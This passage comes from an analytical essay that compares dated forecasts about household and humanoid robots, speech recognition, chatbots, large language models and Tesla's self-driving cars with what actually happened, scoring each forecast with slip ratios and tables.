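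Gates's article also brought the association's forecast for 2025 to a much wider audience, presenting it as growth from "about $5 billion today" to more than $50 billion worldwide. The starting figure is puzzling, because the 5 billion yen that Komatsu gave for home robots in Japan was worth only about $43 million, and world spending on household robots had not reached $5 billion even in 2017. Japan's robot makers earned roughly $5 billion a year in total (500 billion yen), but nearly all of it came from factory robots. Gates's readers may therefore have seen a forecast of tenfold growth from a market that mostly did not exist yet.

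Analysts with no robots to sell made errors of a similar size. *Robots are marching into homes* (Swartz, 2012) reported a prediction by the market research firm ABI Research that sales of personal robots would pass $15 billion by 2015. That is seven times what consumers spent on household robots two years after the deadline. So makers' wish to sell their products can't fully explain the optimism, although research firms also have customers in the industry.

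### Pepper

Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese telecommunications group SoftBank, put a large humanoid on sale for the home, which Toyota, Honda and Sony had not done. SoftBank had bought a majority of the French robot maker Aldebaran in 2012. On 5 June 2014 Son unveiled its robot Pepper, a 1.2-meter figure on wheels with a tablet on its chest. SoftBank (2014) promised that Pepper would read people's emotions and that people could talk to it naturally, "just like they would with friends and family". Son spoke of "affectionate robots that make people smile".

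SoftBank missed its launch date by less than four months. It sold 300 Peppers to app developers in February 2015 and began selling to the public in June. More broadly, Son hoped robots would move from factories into daily life, as computers had moved from offices into homes and pockets. He set no deadline for this, so it has no slip ratio, but Pepper sold poorly. SoftBank had about 27,000 Peppers built and stopped production in 2020 as unsold robots piled up. By 2021 it was selling fewer than a hundred in some months, according to internal documents described in Nussey's article *SoftBank's robotics ambitions short circuit as Pepper loses power*.

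One reason was Pepper's price of 198,000 yen plus 14,800 yen a month, or about 731,000 yen over three years ($6,700 at the 2021 exchange rate). For that money, a family got a robot that could hold simple conversations and sing songs with gestures, but often broke down. Morten Paulsen, an analyst at the brokerage CLSA, told Nussey that there was very little Pepper could do that an iPad couldn't. SoftBank turned to shops and restaurants, where a robot can greet customers from a script, but some of these businesses returned their robots when the leases ended.

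Son had bought a company, founded another to develop emotion software and put Peppers into SoftBank's own phone shops, which propped up early sales. Given how much he spent, he probably believed what he said, but that didn't show whether households had any use for the robot.

Pepper is also a partial counterexample to the idea that robots came late and language software came early. SoftBank had promised a companion that could talk, but conversation was among the product's weakest features. A simpler machine with better software, even a tablet on wheels, might have sold.

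SoftBank's managers disagreed about Pepper's future. According to minutes of a meeting in May 2021, the company would stop selling new Peppers by 2023 but keep selling refurbished ones. The company disputed the minutes, and Kazutaka Hasumi, the robot division's chief marketing officer, told Nussey, "We will still be selling Pepper in five years." Those five years ended in July 2026, but the forecast is hard to score because it doesn't specify whether a refurbished robot or a new design with the same name would count.

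The same division had more success with Whiz, a robot vacuum cleaner for businesses. Whiz could clean only open spaces, and sales staff struggled at first to find customers willing to pay $500 a month. But during the pandemic, SoftBank took orders for 8,000 in one quarter, almost a third of the total number of Peppers it had ever made.

### Skeptics, vacuum cleaners and warehouses

Some people in the industry had expected roughly this. Paolo Pirjanian was chief scientist and general manager of Evolution Robotics, a California company that supplied vision software for Sony's AIBO. At a conference in 2005, he said he would not want an ASIMO in his house because there was "no obvious killer application" for it there. He expected robots to arrive inside cars, toys and simple appliances, according to Laser Focus World's *Greetings, Humanoid* (2005). Asked about the ministry's date of 2018 for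 humanoids in public facilities, he answered that "there is no Moore's law for robotics", referring to the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A humanoid depends on many separate technologies, and Pirjanian thought such machines might not appear until 2040.

Mark Tilden, who had built robots for NASA and was designing a walking toy, made the economic argument a year earlier. He told MIT Technology Review that a household humanoid would have to tell a plate from a Frisbee and handle glasses without breaking them, and that all this work would produce a dishwasher that cost half a million dollars. Both men had a commercial interest in small, cheap robots, as Son did in Pepper.

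Komatsu, who was outside the industry, reached a similar view, and his advice has proved sound. He recommended starting with the best shape for one task, rather than a human shape, and adding functions gradually. Robot vacuum cleaners were then about two years old. iRobot sold its Roomba for about $200, while Electrolux charged 1,500 euros for a rival. Komatsu thought it "highly likely" that robot vacuums would become cheaper and widely used, because people bought them to clean floors and not out of curiosity.

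By 2017, robot vacuums and lawnmowers accounted for most of what consumers spent on household robots. They are an exception to the failed predictions about robots. Warehouse robots are another exception, and a large one. Amazon announced its millionth in mid-2025. Most of these machines move shelves and packages around buildings that Amazon has arranged for them, so they avoid much of the difficulty of working in a private home.

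Pirjanian was also right that strong sales would not make the business financially secure. He calculated that the maker of a $200 robot vacuum could hope for a return of only 2% to 4%, so an electronics company might consider even a million sales a failure. In December 2025, iRobot filed for bankruptcy after years of competition from cheaper Chinese rivals.

### How many humanoids makers ship

Humanoids finally began to sell in large numbers in 2025, mostly in China. Estimates for that year run from more than 13,000, by the research firm Omdia, to more than 18,000, the figure in IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). The counts for the first half of 2026 differ even more:

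| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, a research firm | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | more than 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, China | more than 30,000 by Chinese makers alone |
| The industry body that Zhang Feng heads, China | more than 40,000 from China alone |

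ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three of these figures. IDC's figure comes from Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), and Zhang's comes from 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The two highest counts come from industry bodies, which have an interest in large numbers, as the Japan Robot Association did in 2000. The counts may also differ in whether they include robots with arms and a torso on a wheeled base.

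Even the lowest figure exceeds every estimate for the whole of 2025, so shipments have grown. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, for a total of more than 38,000 in nine months. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, dominate the market. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot had built 20,000 robots in total by September and that Unitree earned a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of the year. American makers ship far fewer robots. Omdia estimates that Figure AI and Tesla, which is developing a humanoid called Optimus, each shipped at most a few hundred in 2025.

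### What the robots do

Most of these machines do not replace a worker. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year were used for entertainment, research or producing training data. Another 19% guided or served visitors, 13% went to factories and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Factories, warehouses and logistics together received about 4,000 robots in those six months, many of them for pilot projects.

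Some humanoids are on production lines. AgiBot has placed groups of robots at plants that make consumer electronics and car parts, and Galbot, another Chinese maker, has tested its robots at the battery manufacturer CATL. Galbot's robots also work in unstaffed pharmacies. But shipment figures do not distinguish a robot that works a full shift alone from one that has a technician standing next to it, so the number of humanoids that do paid work without an operator is unknown, though it is certainly much smaller than the number shipped.

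*Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who considers most humanoids "still performative rather than functional". In 2025, many of the orders in China came from state-owned companies, for power plants, data centers or entertainment. The Chinese government warned that year of a possible bubble in the industry, which had more than 140 manufacturers.

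Growth since the summer has come mainly from shops, theme parks and other public places. If showing visitors around counts as "general work", the Japanese industry ministry's forecast of 2018 was about eight years too early, and Pirjanian's forecast of 2040 was about fourteen years too late. If the term also has to cover cleaning, carrying and repairs, neither forecast has come true yet.

In private homes, people still do much of the robots' work. A customer in Beijing tried a cleaning service that sends a human cleaner along with a robot that sorts shoes, folds clothes and changes garbage bags. She found the robot amazing to watch, but slow and too big for a small home.

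The most advanced attempt to sell a humanoid to American households is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. 1X planned to bring NEO into homes at the end of 2026 for $20,000, or $499 a month, with human operators controlling it at first, according to Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*. The Russian magazine Computerra reported in October that NEO was on sale, but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset was controlling it. A video shows its hands screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes, but engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or steered them remotely, as 钟 (2026) notes in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*. 1X plans to split chores between software and people, giving the software more of them as it learns.

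NEO's operator moves the robot's arms, whereas Waymo's remote staff advise a car that drives itself. When an operator loads the dishwasher through NEO, 1X has met the product milestone, but a person is still doing the housework. Brooks expects walking humanoids to remain unsafe to be near people until at least 2036, unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems.

### Forecasts for 2026 to 2030

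Makers' near-term targets will be easy to check. UBTECH, a Chinese company that sells mainly to factories, raised its 2026 forecast for Walker S robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. It delivered only about a thousand humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year, so it needs to ship at least four times as many in the second. Matrix Robotics, in Shanghai, told Chan that it could deliver 5,000 robots in 2026, depending on orders. By June it had received about 1,000 orders and built a few hundred robots.

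The large forecasts of humanoid shipments for 2030 come mostly from market researchers. IDC expects more than 510,000 a year, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a forecast of 500,000. Omdia expects more than a million a year by the early 2030s. IDC's figure requires growth of about 95% a year for five years, from 18,000 in 2025. That is fast, but slower than the 126% that the Japan Robot Association's forecast required, and the humanoid market is ahead of schedule so far. If shipments reach 50,000 in 2026, as Counterpoint expects, they would then need to grow 79% a year to meet IDC's forecast.

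The robots' uses are much less certain. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted more than 100,000 installed humanoids by 2027, with logistics, manufacturing and the car industry taking 72% of that year's installations. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, the total would pass 100,000 around the middle of 2027. But factories and logistics took only 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple to match the forecast for 2027. Buyers who want robots for shows and research can provide enough orders for a few years, but probably not enough for half a million machines a year.

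The makers' own managers are more cautious than these forecasts. Issac Li, head of marketing at EngineAI, whose humanoids dance and box, said the next step was "more real-life scenarios". AgiBot told Global Times that building a working prototype is an "entirely separate" challenge from supplying, delivering and maintaining robots in large numbers. Eric Guo, founder and chief executive of AI² Robotics, told Chan that mass production was "still at the very early stage" and that collecting enough varied training data could take years. Toyota's officials were more confident in 2005, when one called teaching household robots to use tools skillfully an "extension" of what the company already did with industrial robots.

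## What software executives said about conversational AI

Bill Gates gave many dates for when computers would understand speech, whereas robot makers seldom give one for a household robot. In *Remarks by Bill Gates* (1997), Gates, then Microsoft's chief executive, told a conference in Orlando that speech would be part of Windows within five years. He admitted that progress had been disappointing, because demonstrations had looked great ten years earlier but "nobody got a good system put together".

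He had a technical reason to expect this to change. Software that handled written language already ran at the limit of a PC's processor, and he expected speech to become possible after the next doubling of computing power. He also had a commercial reason. If Microsoft was not the first to put speech recognition into an operating system, he said, "somebody's going to come along and replace us". Carmakers had a similar fear when they gave dates for self-driving cars in 2016.

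In the same interview, Gates was too pessimistic about broadband. He said it would probably take a decade before even 25% of homes had connections faster than dial-up. By 2007, nearly half of American adults had broadband at home, according to Pew Research Center surveys.

### Six forecasts about speech

These are Gates's main dated forecasts about speech, although the wording of some is only just precise enough to score:

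| Date | Forecast | Horizon (years) | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 1987 | "Serious voice recognition" in 20 years | 20 | Late (Oct 2011) | 1.2 |
| Nov 1995 | Computers can decipher any spoken sentence within ten years | 10 | Late as conversation (Sept 2023); hit as dictation (June 1997) | 2.8; 0.2 |
| Oct 1997 | Speech recognition in Windows within five years | 5 | Late (Jan 2007) | 1.9 |
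| Oct 1997 | Speech "perfected" well enough to be a standard part of the interface within ten years | 10 | Late as near-perfect recognition (Oct 2016); hit as a standard feature (Jan 2007) | 1.9; 0.9 |
| Feb 2008 | More searches by speech than by keyboard in five years | 5 | Open | at least 3.8 |
| Jan 2015 | Speech understanding and translation "very good" within ten years | 10 | Hit (by Sept 2023) | 0.9 or less |

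In 1987 Gates told the magazine *OMNI* he expected to wake up, ask for "some nice Da Vinci stuff" and see it on his ceiling. Smithsonian Magazine's *1987 Predictions From Bill Gates* (2012) compares this with Siri, the voice assistant Apple added to the iPhone in October 2011. Few people have ceilings that display paintings, but a phone could respond to that kind of request less than five years after the date Gates had forecast.

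The accuracy of the 1995 forecast in Gates's book *The Road Ahead* depends on what "decipher" means. If it means transcribing speech, dictation programs could do that by 1997, though with many errors. But the passage, which is in Elon University's database of old predictions, is about exchanges with a computer becoming "quite conversational". Spoken conversation with a computer about almost any subject became possible only in September 2023, when OpenAI added voice conversations to its chatbot ChatGPT.

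Bill Gates's ten-year forecast of October 1997, quoted in Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008), can also be judged right or wrong. Windows Vista, which included speech recognition, went on general sale in January 2007, nine months before the deadline. But the speech recognition was far from perfect, and in a public demonstration in 2006 it had turned "Dear Mom" into "Dear aunt". In October 2016, Microsoft's researchers reported that their latest system transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professionals do, and the World Economic Forum's *The breakthrough Bill Gates is waiting for* (2017) described it as better than a human stenographer.

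On the first reading in each row, one of the six forecasts is a hit, four came true late and one is still open. The median slip ratio is 1.9, compared with at least 1.8 for the car and technology executives who forecast driverless cars. On the more generous readings, the median for these six falls to about 1. Six forecasts by one man can't represent a whole industry, but they don't fit the idea that software leaders were always too cautious about language.

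In 2005 the blogger Matthew Thomas collected Bill Gates's claims since 1997 and found 18 target dates for speech recognition to become mainstream, ranging from 2001 to 2015. *See BillG follow the DRY Principle* (Tilkov, 2005) reprinted the summary. If Siri made speech recognition mainstream in 2011, 17 of the 18 dates were too early. If being included in Windows counts as mainstream, nine were right. The stricter test fits Gates's own remarks better. In an October 2007 interview, reprinted in Microsoft's *Bill Gates talks about Speech Recognition*, he said that a feature millions of people love can still be "obscure" in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

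Thomas was looking for a repeated mistake, so his list shows Gates's worst forecasts. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 15 predictions Bill Gates made in 1999* (2017) instead presents 15 forecasts from another of Gates's books, starting with price-comparison websites, as "eerily prescient".

Other statements are too vague to put on any list. MIT News reports that Gates expected "big progress" in speech and vision in the decade after 1999. In an undated interview in Microsoft's *Bill Gates on Speech Recognition*, he said it was "hard to pick a date" but expected speech to go mainstream within about ten years and become the main way of entering text on a phone, where most people still type.

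### More searches by speech than by typing

In *College Tour*, Gates (2008) told students at Carnegie Mellon University that computer scientists had been "a little optimistic" about speech, and joked that they had "only missed how soon we'd have it right by a couple of decades". He then forecast that within five years people would do more searches by speech than with a keyboard, which was also much too early.

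Gates had evidence for his forecast. Microsoft had bought Tellme, whose software already handled most calls to directory assistance in the United States and improved as it learned from its mistakes. According to Speech Technology's *Bill Opens the Gates for Speech*, Tellme said it processed 10 billion search requests a year. This showed that the software could cope with spoken requests. It didn't show that people searching the web would want to speak when they could type, because people who call directory assistance have to speak anyway.

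At the time, Daniel Hong of the research firm Datamonitor told Speech Technology that he couldn't see people who had a keyboard using speech to search. His colleague Ri Pierce-Grove expected speech to matter more and more for searches on phones, but only as one of several methods. Jim Larson, a consultant who was more hopeful about speech, conceded that buttons and touchscreens were more private and less prone to error. Their view has held up better than Gates's. In May 2016, three years after his deadline, Google said that 20% of searches in its app and on Android phones in the United States were spoken. Including searches on desktop computers, where typing is easier, would have lowered the share.

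Press reports made the forecast sound even bolder. Speech Technology wrote that Gates expected people to "discard their keyboards", and Techdirt wrote that he expected speech to replace them. But Gates said in the talk, "I'm not saying that the keyboard goes away", so scoring him from the news coverage would mean judging a forecast he didn't make.

Gates's forecast failed more because of people's habits than the technology. Speech recognition became very accurate in the following decade, but people kept typing. A reader of Tilkov's blog, who had tried speech recognition on a home computer in 1981, had already explained in 2005 that if everyone in an open-plan office talked to a computer, "the babble would be unbearable".

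### IBM's Watson

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering computer Watson beat two champions of the American television quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The next day, IBM and the speech software company Nuance said they expected the first products from their joint work on Watson for medicine in 18 to 24 months. Almost exactly two years later, IBM presented its first commercial Watson products, developed with the insurer WellPoint and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The forecast was therefore a hit, with a slip ratio of 1.0, unless it covered only products made with Nuance.

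IBM had a Watson product on time, but it was not useful to doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson adviser for cancer specialists and then shelved it. Advising on a patient's treatment is harder than answering a quiz question with one short, known answer, because patient records are long and incomplete and doctors may disagree about what to do.

The sales that IBM's chief executive, Virginia Rometty, hoped for were much further from reality. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2014 that she had told managers she hoped Watson would bring in $10 billion a year within ten years. Watson had earned less than $100 million in the previous three years. In January 2022, with less than two years of the ten left, IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business. The count excludes Rometty's statement because it was a hope and she expressed it inside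 the company.

In October 2016 Rometty said publicly that Watson would touch a billion people by the end of 2017. The forecast has a date but no clear milestone, because "touch" might, for example, include everyone who used the popular weather service that IBM owned.

In *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*, Jones (2023) recalls that in 2014 Watson was the system that made people ask what AI would do to jobs. Watson never competed with ChatGPT.

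### The chatbots of 2016

In March 2016 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told software developers that bots were like new applications that people could talk to. Two weeks later Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, opened its Messenger service to bots from other businesses. He said people should be able to write to a company "in the same way you message a friend".

On the day of the launch, *Bot Brigade Set to Arrive at Facebook’s F8 Conference* (Griffith, 2016) described the future that these companies imagined. People would use bots to order a car in the office messenger Slack or get makeup tips from the cosmetics chain Sephora in the chat app Kik. Slack had created an $80 million fund for bot startups. Bots were cheaper to build than apps, and Facebook needed them to make money from messaging because advertisements would be too intrusive in a private conversation.

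Neither Nadella nor Zuckerberg said when bots would replace apps, so their statements don't count as forecasts under the scoring rule and have no slip ratio. They are included here because they gave developers good reason to start building bots immediately.

Tens of thousands of bots appeared on Messenger. Most searched the user's message for keywords that a developer had linked to prewritten replies, and could not reply sensibly if they found none. In The Ringer's *The Chatbot Revolution Is on Hold* (2017), the mobile analyst Chetan Sharma called the typical chatbot "a glorified search engine", and many were little more than a company's mobile web page in a chat window. Five months after the launch, David Marcus, who ran Messenger, said that bots had been "really overhyped, very, very quickly" and that Facebook's first tools were not good enough to replace ordinary apps.

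More ambitious bots did no better. A week before Nadella's speech, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to write racist messages. Google's messaging app Allo included an assistant that was better than most Messenger bots, but a year after Google announced the app, it was not among the 400 most downloaded. Facebook's own assistant, M, could handle a wide range of requests, but only because employees took over when the software got stuck. Like the home robot NEO, it relied on people for much of the work. Facebook closed M in January 2018 and had never offered it to more than a small group in California.

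In April 2017, an article in The Ringer suggested that text chat might be obsolete before anyone built a good chatbot, because Amazon and Google were selling speakers that people could talk to. Five and a half years later, ChatGPT became very popular, and people used it by typing into a text box on a web page. The failure of the 2016 bots had shown that scripted bots could not hold a conversation, but some observers took it to mean that people didn't want to chat with a computer.

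### Surprise after 2020

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Because of these models, several leaders admitted from 2022 on that AI had advanced faster than they had expected, or that its abilities had arrived in a different order.

| Speaker | When | Statement | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 2014 | Computers are nowhere near judgment, creativity or empathy | Recorded at the time; no date |
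| Bill Gates | 2017 | Computers can't read a textbook and pass a test | Recorded at the time; no date |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2022 | People had expected AI to do physical work first and creative work last | Recollection, about other people |
| Bill Gates | 2023 | He had expected a biology exam to take OpenAI two or three years | Recollection |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | 2023 | He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more | Recollection |
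| John Schulman, OpenAI | 2023 | He had not expected ChatGPT to become so popular | Recollection |

In the best-known example, Gates underestimated how quickly OpenAI could build an AI that would pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. In an essay reprinted in SHRM's *The Age of AI has Begun* (2023), he writes that he set the company this challenge in mid-2022 and expected it to take two or three years, but OpenAI finished in a few months. He chose biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as facts, and OpenAI was not allowed to train the model specifically for the questions. According to GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance*, the model got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right and did very well on the open questions too.

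If Gates remembers correctly, the slip ratio was about 0.1, lower than for any forecast about robots or cars. But he published his expectation of "two or three years" only after the model had passed, so nobody else can check whether it was a firm estimate in 2022 or a casual guess. His 2017 remark is better evidence because it was public five years before the exam. Answering questions on Reddit, he said "the big milestone" would be for computers to read and understand information as people do, and that they could not yet read a textbook and pass a test. He saw a real obstacle but did not say how long it would last.

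Recollections have other weaknesses. People who were not surprised have little reason to write an essay about it, so surprised people are easier to find. A story about astonishing progress is also good publicity. Altman runs OpenAI, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in it by the time Gates told his story. But people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it, which would make leaders understate their surprise. It would therefore be wrong to dismiss their admissions.

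At a conference in 2014, Altman, who was then president of the startup investor Y Combinator and did not yet run an AI company, said that a "computer doctor" would handle numbers better than people, but that in cases needing judgment, creativity or empathy "we are nowhere near any computer system" that was any good. Jones compares this with what Altman said at the same conference in 2023: "Creativity has been easier for AI than people thought." Altman added that ten years earlier he would not have predicted GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. His 2014 statement was probably true when he made it. It described the software of 2014 and gave no date for future progress, so it can't be called too late, whereas Gates's forecasts about speech were too early.

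In April 2022, when OpenAI released an image generator, Altman wrote in *DALL•E 2* that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would first affect physical work, then office work, and that "maybe someday it could do creative work". He said it now looked as if the order would be reversed. He did not say that he had held the earlier view himself, but his 2014 remark shows that he had shared at least the part about creativity.

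Hinton, who is known for his research on neural networks, was a vice president at Google until 2023. In May 2015 he told the Guardian that computers would have common sense within a decade and that Google was close to software capable of natural conversation. "Common sense" is too vague to score, but ChatGPT appeared seven and a half years later. He had been more cautious about general intelligence. In 2023 he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. Soon afterwards he put it at 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

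Hinton was less sure how to achieve this. A University of Sheffield chronology of speech technology has an entry from September 2017: "AI pioneer Geoff Hinton says we need to start over." He had doubts about back-propagation, the standard method of training neural networks, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it. Companies later used the same method to train large language models.

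Two people at OpenAI knew what ChatGPT could do but underestimated how many people would use it, the opposite of Gates's mistake about spoken searches. Willison (2025) quotes Schulman, one of the company's founders, who had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not "this level of mainstream popularity". His colleague Sandhini Agarwal said that people who work on such models every day forget how surprising they can be to outsiders.

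### Leaders who were roughly right in advance

In January 2015, Gates answered questions on Reddit and predicted that speech understanding and translation would become very good within ten years. He also said that robot tasks like picking fruit or moving a hospital patient "will be solved" in that time (Design News, 2015). The language forecast came true more than a year early. The robot forecast has not yet come true, and its slip ratio is at least 1.2. A few companies sell fruit-picking machines, but people still pick most soft fruit by hand, and nurses still move patients. Gates made both forecasts on the same day and for the same period, so his temperament can't explain the difference in outcome. Part of the difference is that "very good" is an easier standard to meet than "solved".

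Zuckerberg also came close, although he stated a goal rather than a forecast. In 2015 he said that one of Facebook's goals for the next five to ten years was to build systems better than people at seeing, hearing and language. By 2025, AI did many language tasks better than most people, but OpenAI had reached that level before Facebook.

Altman's forecasts improved after he became head of OpenAI. In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he predicted that within five years computer programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. GPT-4 could do both in March 2023, so the forecast came true three years early, with a slip ratio of 0.4. He expected assembly-line work to take up to ten years, which put physical work after office work. In a tweet from the same year, described in Swipe File's *Sam Altman 2021 AI Prediction (it came true)*, he predicted that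 AI would lower the price of work at a computer faster than that of physical work. He also said in the tweet, more than a year before ChatGPT, that he, like most people, had expected the opposite, which is the clearest admission of surprise in his record.

By then Altman could base his forecasts on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020 that could write passable articles and simple programs. No leader had a comparable system to work from in 2015. It is easier to predict improvements to a technology that already works than to predict the first working version, as Waymo's forecasts for new cities also showed.

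None of these leaders' statements from the 2010s predicts that conversational computers would take a long time to arrive. The closest are Altman's 2014 remark and Gates's 2017 remark, but both describe the technology at the time. The leaders under-predicted language AI mostly by not forecasting it. They had promised talking computers for years, but stopped after the chatbots of 2016 disappointed people, and said little about when better ones would come. They may have expected slow progress, but they may also have had no opinion or not wanted to repeat an embarrassing promise.

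### The forecasts beside the chatbots of 2026

ChatGPT gained a million users in its first five days and had 800 million by November 2025, according to Willison. As of late 2026, chatbots can read a textbook and pass a test on it, translate a conversation as it happens, and write working software from a spoken request. They go well beyond both the abilities Gates described in 1995 and those he thought were missing in 2017.

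The forecasts about how people would use computers have been less accurate than those about what AI would be able to do. Phones are still full of apps ten years after Nadella and Zuckerberg presented bots as the next step. Speech has not replaced typing, and many users choose to type even to chatbots that understand speech almost perfectly.

Gates gave the best description of today's conversational AI in 1997, but he did not say when it would arrive. An interviewer asked him whether computers would soon be so fast that software could be wasteful. He answered that programmers would need all the power they could get until a computer could speak perfect English, understand everything a person said to it and "learn in the same way that an assistant would learn". Chatbots now speak perfect English and come close to understanding everything people say to them. To learn, they mostly keep notes on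 earlier conversations, because the model itself does not normally change while someone is using it.

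## Two complete records: Elon Musk on Tesla and Rodney Brooks on everyone

A complete record of one person's forecasts includes the successes, unlike a collection of remembered quotations. It also lets us compare the same person's forecasts on different subjects. If one executive is three months late with a factory and ten years late with a self-driving car, an optimistic temperament can't fully explain the difference.

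Two people have left something close to a complete record of their forecasts. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, forecasts dates so often that other people keep lists of them. Brooks published a list of his own forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has graded it every year since.

### Musk on self-driving, 2013 to 2018

In September 2013 Musk said that Tesla's cars should be able to drive 90% of miles by themselves within three years. A year later he expected this in 2015, at least on highways. In October 2015 Tesla released Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises, so the highway part of that forecast came true. His forecasts about cars that need no driver did much worse:

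| Date | Forecast | Horizon (years) | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2014 | Technology for a fully autonomous car ready in five or six years | 6 | at least 2.0 |
| Oct 2015 | A Tesla capable of full autonomy in about three years | 3 | at least 3.7 |
| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | 2 | at least 5.4 |
| Jan 2016 | Owners can summon their car from across the country within two years | 2 | at least 5.4 |
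| June 2016 | Complete autonomy in less than two years | 2 | at least 5.2 |
| Apr 2017 | A Tesla crosses the country by December with nobody touching the controls | 0.7 | about 13 |
| Apr 2017 | Drivers can sleep at the wheel in about two years | 2 | at least 4.8 |
| Mar 2018 | Self-driving covers all kinds of driving by the end of 2019 | 1.8 | at least 4.8 |
| Nov 2018 | Full self-driving in 2019 | 1.2 | at least 6.9 |

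Musk's median ratio is at least 5.2, compared with at least 1.8 for the sixteen forecasts by other car and technology executives. Musk's ratios assume that he meant a car that its owner can use, since that is what Tesla sells. The driver still has to supervise Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. If a taxi with no supervisor on board is enough, Tesla reached the milestone in January 2026, and the ratio for his December 2015 forecast, for example, becomes 5.0. The figure for the cross-country trip is uncertain because it relies on a reader's comment in CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered*. According to the comment, a Tesla seems to have made the trip about eight years late, with people doing the charging.

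Musk's earliest forecast was the least wrong. By December 2015 he had cut his estimate from five or six years to two, as Korosec (2015) pointed out at the time in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*. Tesla had released Autopilot two months before, and its success may have made the remaining work look easy. Yet Musk described the difficulty well in the same interview, saying that a "cool demo" is easy but software for millions of roads in every kind of weather is hard. He still thought thousands of people could finish the job in two years.

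Musk promised "level 4" autonomy, with fewer accidents than a human driver. Level 4 was then the highest on the American regulator's scale and meant a car that does all the driving for an entire trip. A taxi that stays inside part of Austin is therefore less than he promised.

### Musk on everything else Tesla makes

Hudson Labs (2026), which sells research software to investors, lists 151 forecasts that Musk made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026. The counts below cover the first 47, which he made by January 2022. Eight came true by their deadline, 36 did not, and three have no verdict, two because they are not due until the end of the decade.

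Hudson Labs's judgments are mostly sound, although it uses the list to advertise its product and a long string of failures attracts readers. Its car delivery figures match the totals Tesla reported, and its summaries of the self-driving forecasts match Musk's recorded words. One summary understates his confidence. Hudson Labs writes that Tesla "expected" its software to be more reliable than a human driver in 2021, while Musk told investors he was "highly confident".

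Some choices in the Musk record are debatable. It counts his delivery forecast for 2020 as a miss because he had said Tesla should comfortably exceed 500,000 cars and it delivered 499,550. It dates Tesla's first robotaxi service to June 2025, although a Tesla employee supervised from inside each car. It also includes hopes and aims, which the scoring rule excludes. Without the five such statements that have come due, 8 of 39 forecasts came true on time, or 21% instead of 18%.

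| Subject | Forecasts with a verdict | On time | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving and robotaxis | 11 | 1 | At least four years late |
| Factories | 5 | 3 | About three months late |
| New models | 7 | 1 | Launches from 10 days to 23 months late; two prices and one driving range never achieved |
| Car production and sales | 7 | 1 | Up to 27% too low, or a year late |
| Batteries and solar roofs | 6 | 0 | Usually less than half the amount forecast |
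| Other | 8 | 2 | Three to seven months late |

By hit rate alone, Musk's self-driving forecasts do not stand out much from his others. He got one of 11 right, compared with 7 of the 33 others. At the rate for the others, he would have got two or three of the 11 right, so the gap could be chance. His one correct self-driving forecast was easy, because he was announcing the release of a test version eight days in advance. Several of his other correct forecasts were easy too. Two of the three correct factory forecasts only concerned when Tesla would announce a location.

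The delays differ far more. Outside self-driving, twelve forecasts came true late on a known date, with a median delay of five months and a median slip ratio of about 1.6. Tesla's factory near Berlin opened less than three months late, and the Cybertruck, a pickup, came 23 months late. But none of the failed self-driving forecasts came true within four years of its deadline.

A milestone that is repeatedly delayed also produces more failed forecasts, because the speaker keeps naming new dates. Musk gave three wrong dates for a single investor event about batteries. Most of the ten self-driving misses likewise concern one unsolved problem, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Counting each milestone once would improve Musk's hit rate, but the delays would be just as long.

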